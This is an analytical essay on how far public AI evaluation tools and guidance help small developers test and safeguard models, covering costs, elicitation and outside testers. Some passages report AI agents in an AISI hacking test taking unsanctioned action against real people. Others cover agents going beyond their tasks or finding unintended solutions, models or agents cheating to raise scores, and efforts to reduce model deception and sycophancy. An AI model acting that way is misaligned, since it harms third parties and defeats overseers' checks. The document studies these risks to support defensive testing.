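AISI has published software for testing models and some material on what to do with the results. Its blog lists principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse (February 2025) and a template for part of a safety case (November 2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The template is for arguing that a model lacks the skills to carry out cyberattacks. The table compares these and other public resources with the eight tasks of an in-house safety team.

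| Task | Public resources | How far they help | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying threats | NIST's Generative AI Profile, Singapore's Starter Kit, TC260's framework | Partly: they list common risks | Knowledge of its own product and users |
| Choosing tests | Inspect Evals, the Starter Kit, NIST's draft on benchmarks | Well for common risks, poorly for one product | Its own questions and correct answers |
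| Running tests | Inspect and its sandboxes, Moonshot | Well | An engineer, a computing budget and skill in elicitation |
| Interpreting results | Inspect Scout, NIST's report on statistics, the Network's guidance | Partly | Someone who knows the subject and can spot a broken test |
| Building safeguards | AISI's principles, NIST's suggested actions | A little: they help to check safeguards | Engineers to write filters or retrain the model |
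| Advising on release | NIST's advice on thresholds, AISI's template | A little | A limit, and a person who can enforce it |
| Monitoring use | NIST's suggested actions | A little | Logs, and staff to read them |
| Responding to incidents | NIST's suggested actions, US practices for incidents in training | A little | People on call and a way to switch the product off |

The comparison mostly supports the hypothesis that governments cover measurement well but cover safeguards, release decisions, monitoring and incident response poorly. Within measurement, though, public resources help much less with interpreting results than with running tests. Developers also get more help with safeguards than the hypothesis suggests, since they can use Inspect to check whether a new filter stops the attacks it should, although they still have to build the filter. Moonshot used its own staff to remove hacking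 material from its training data, and made its own decision to give up some capability by doing so.

Governments have good reasons to concentrate on measurement. Thousands of developers can run the same test, but a filter has to fit one product's code and users. Monitoring means reading customers' conversations, which few companies would let a government do. An institute that advised a company to release a model would share the blame if the model caused harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is starting to work on practices for the development process itself, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) focuses on the most advanced developers, and AISI does not intend to make the practices compulsory.

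The gaps matter less to an application developer, because the lab that trained the model it uses has usually built some safeguards and may monitor for misuse. A small lab that trains its own model has to do all eight tasks. If it publishes the weights, it can't monitor other people's copies, so it depends more on the tests it runs before release.

For the firm with the lease-reading tool, public resources would save a useful but modest amount of time. With them, its first pass through NIST's framework would take about 150 hours. Suppose that without Inspect an engineer would need another 30 hours to write testing software, and that without NIST's guidance the founders would need another 10 to plan the work. The resources would then save 40 of 190 hours, or about a fifth. The firm would spend most of the remaining time talking to customers, writing questions and answers, and fixing the product,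 nearly all of which it has to do itself.

### Why a score is hard to interpret

Two teams can run the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions because one is better at elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, calls this work "part science, part craft". A tester might give the model a command line, prompt it to break a problem into steps, or select the best of several answers it generates. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

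In its published checklist for this work, AISI advises testers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and find and fix gross failures before they trust a result. Small firms can do all of that. But AISI's staff are still working out shared norms for the more intuitive parts of elicitation, and a firm's only tester has no colleagues to learn them from.

The computing budget also changes the result. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, reports how models performed on hacking tasks when allowed more tokens. The best models' 80% time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

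AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens to do a minute of human work, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. A tester who sees only failures can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In March, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on AISI's hacking tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out to about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, going from 50 to 100 million tokens would raise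 success to about 35%. This is the same gain as going from 2 to 4 million, but it would take 50 million extra tokens per attempt instead of 2 million.

Not every test needs a large token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. A firm that sells a health chatbot can probably test it with a small token budget, but a lab whose model writes and runs code can't assume that.

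The firm also has to decide what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and credited the best one. On a set of expert-level questions, extra submissions added about 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they didn't. An attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, so allowing repeated attempts with feedback makes sense for a hacking test. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash can't check the answer, so a test of that product should count the first reply. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, HealthBench scores fell the most.

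Mistakes in testing can make a model look safer than it is. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI case study, describes a review of 6,390 records of agents at work, which found refusals and faulty tools among the problems. Both problems lower the score in a test of dangerous skills, so a less competent tester may get a more reassuring result. In the lease firm's accuracy test, by contrast, a broken document search would make the tool look bad, and someone would probably investigate.

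AISI keeps improving the software for this kind of checking. In the autumn it released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the record. A small firm can use Transect for free, but it still needs someone who knows enough about hacking, medicine or leases to interpret the agent's work.

### What a hard test costs

Suppose a small lab wants to know whether its new model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each could use a billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or $10,000 at $10 per million. A full-length run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten would cost about $850, close to the lower figure.

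Most small labs could afford to do this once. But if the model succeeded in five of the ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% would take about 100 attempts and cost $10,000 to $100,000. The lab would have to pay again after every substantial change to the model.

Shorter tasks cost less per run, but the cost of a full suite adds up. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, a suite of 71 tasks with five attempts at each, the size McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost about $3,550 per model. Staff time may cost more. Assuming a rate of $100 an hour, an engineer would cost $4,000 for a week of setting up the test and reading the logs.

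Two recent methods could reduce the cost of testing. AISI's free tool optstop keeps testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving. It analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind CAISI's capability scale, and chose each model's next question based on its earlier answers. For several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

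That would make it practical to retest a fine-tuned model every week. However, the method can pick the best ten questions only after many models have answered the whole set, so the lease firm couldn't use it on questions its lawyer had just written. Ten answers may also estimate the overall score well but reveal very few of the failures an engineer needs to fix.

A small developer can save even more by skipping tests it doesn't need. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises three conditions for requiring a developer to run a costly evaluation. The test should give meaningful information about the risk, there should be no equally good test that is less burdensome, and the information should be worth the cost. A simulated network attack fails the first condition for a lease-reading tool. A lab that has fine-tuned a coding model could sensibly start with a few dozen short hacking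 tasks. If the model fails nearly all of them with a generous budget, the billion-token test probably won't add much.

The hardest tests also go out of date quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed The Last Ones before April. By December, two had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, although it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Only a large organisation can keep building replacements at that pace. A small lab with a weaker model could still learn a lot from an older test, so institutes would help these labs by releasing tests that no longer challenge leading models, where that is safe. AISI's hacking tasks are private, so for now a small lab has to use public substitutes such as Cybench.

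### Dangerous tests need skilled staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in one of the institute's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident shows that risky tests need skilled staff even at a well-funded institute. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made the changes by October and could resume most of its testing.

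AISI's staff used to give agents internet access in hacking tests routinely. They now have to justify it, and they can control more precisely what the agents reach. New monitoring can flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test runs. When designing tests, staff now assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task, so they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task can be solved by the intended route, because an agent that can't find that solution may look for another.

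Several AISI teams worked on these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. A small firm can copy the principles but would struggle to build the monitoring. The Australian government's cybersecurity website offers some help in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November. *Securing AI testing environments* advises testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, limit its permissions, use passwords and keys that staff can quickly revoke, and practise shutting a test down. It also warns them not to rely on prompts or the model's own safeguards for containment.

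The website lists small and medium businesses as an audience for this guidance, but the document is mainly for senior leaders such as chief information security officers, and many small firms don't have one. It also covers only testing environments, not products that customers are already using. A small developer without a security specialist should probably run only tests that work without internet access and pay someone else to run the dangerous ones.

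### Buying in the expertise

A developer can hire a testing firm when needed, and Singapore's programme helps companies find one. Knovel Engineering spent 25 days testing Earlybird's accounting agents. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that would cost $25,000, far less than a full-time specialist's salary. But Earlybird would have to pay for more testing after major changes, and an outside tester isn't there when something goes wrong outside working hours. Earlybird's own staff would also have to help with each test.

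Few small developers can get a government to test their models for free. AISI said in an early statement of its approach that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. Both the institute and the number of models have grown since then.

Private testers also have problems with access and cost. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers of leading models now get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share a connection that limits how much they can use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames this on their dependence on the labs' goodwill. Small developers could offer much better access, since they have more reason to want the help, but they would find the cost harder to deal with. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a company had asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished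 software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Outside testing also creates a security risk. A study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found no common framework for giving evaluators access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A small lab that wants to keep its weights secret should give testers a temporary account instead of a copy of the model.

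If many developers shared the same testers, each would pay less for expensive tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms, at first for critical national infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. They also want Inspect to become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. More competition could then lower prices for small developers. They acknowledge that their proposals would widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

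The most ambitious proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a US federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An assigned auditor would have less reason to please the company than a tester the company chose, as in Singapore. The federation writes that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. That criticism is fair for most small developers, whose products no government has tested, but it is exaggerated as a general claim, since CAISI and AISI have tested Chinese models without being asked.

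The fees would determine whether small firms could afford the clearinghouse. If large companies paid in proportion to their revenue, they could subsidise the rest. A fee of 0.01% of revenue would raise $2 million from a company with revenue of $20 billion, enough for 80 audits at $25,000 each. But because the scheme is voluntary, the large company would need a reason to join, such as customers who insisted on it. The developers with the most to hide could stay out, as they can in Singapore.

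*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a proposal from Oxford University, also recommends accreditation, public tools and help matching evaluators with AI companies. These schemes would give developers better access to testers, but none would provide a small firm with engineers to fix the problems they find.

### AI agents as safety staff

AI agents can do some of that fixing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents at Anthropic the job of alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

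This is promising for firms that fine-tune open models, because they work with the same kind of model and seldom employ anyone who knows how to reduce sycophancy. It also makes public tests more valuable, because an agent needs a score to work towards, and libraries such as Inspect Evals contain many tests that provide one. A firm could choose a test, let an agent try different training methods overnight and keep the one that scored best.

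The firm would have to guard against an agent that improved the score without improving the model. For example, a model trained to be less sycophantic might start contradicting customers who are right. The firm should withhold some test questions from the agent and test the model's ordinary usefulness. It should also read the records itself, in case the agent or the model cheated.

Models are much worse at judging which safety work is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even that model may have done little better than guessing. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2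 Astra, scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed, and the human figure suggests that people find these choices hard too. Even so, the results should concern a firm without a safety specialist, because it would depend most on an agent's judgement about what to fix and have nobody on staff who could tell when that judgement was poor. At a large lab, an experienced researcher can discard the agent's bad ideas.

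Agents could also help after release by reading logs around the clock and alerting someone to unusual behaviour. For a firm with no night staff, that may be the most useful thing they can do. The firm would still have to decide what counts as unusual and whether the agent may switch the product off without a person's approval.

### Two people instead of twenty

Optimists argue that shared infrastructure lets a two-person team do what once took twenty. UK AISI says it spent two years building its testing system, and a newcomer can download much of it in an afternoon. Even Apollo, which already had its own framework, switched to AISI's Inspect. If Inspect runs the tests, a model scans the logs and an agent tries out fixes, two good people can spend their time on questions that need judgement. A small firm also has fewer products and users to worry about than a leading lab, so it may never need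 a team of twenty.

The argument is strongest for organisations that only test models. Cutting a team from twenty people to two means removing 90% of its work. Suppose twelve of the twenty build and run tests, while the other eight handle safeguards, releases, monitoring and incidents. If public tools and agents removed 90% of the testing work, the team would still need about nine people: eight for the other tasks and 1.2 for testing. Cutting it to two would require similar savings in the other tasks, where governments offer little and agents are still unproven.

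Sceptics worry that free tools give unearned assurance to firms where nobody can act on bad results. A firm can run a ready-made test, paste the score into a customer's questionnaire and look as careful as a competitor with real expertise. If a faulty tool made a dangerous model fail every hacking task, the firm would report the failures as evidence that the model is safe. Its customers might then ask fewer questions. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists avoiding "performative compliance" among its main concerns for 2026.

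A firm with no safety staff would probably release its product with or without these tools, and even a crude test may catch an obvious fault. That is a good reason to let anyone use the tools, but a weaker reason to treat a score as evidence of safety, because a customer who relies on the score may be worse off than one who knows the product is untested.

There seem to be no published studies or interviews in which small developers say whether public tools have replaced safety staff or made the developers overconfident. The closest evidence is indirect. In the Federal Reserve's survey of small businesses, some lacked the staff time even to adopt AI, which supports the sceptics. The small companies in Singapore's programme did get useful tests done, but with help from outside specialists. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, is examining who gets left out of AI assurance, with a focus on developing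 countries. Its working group includes Microsoft, Mastercard, Adobe and several companies that sell assurance, but apparently no small firm that builds ordinary AI products.

Until someone does that research, a customer can tell which kind of firm it is dealing with by asking who could have stopped the release and what test result would have made them do it. A firm that had only run the software would have a score but couldn't answer these questions. The lease firm could answer that its head of product would have stopped the release if more than 2% of the answers had been wrong.
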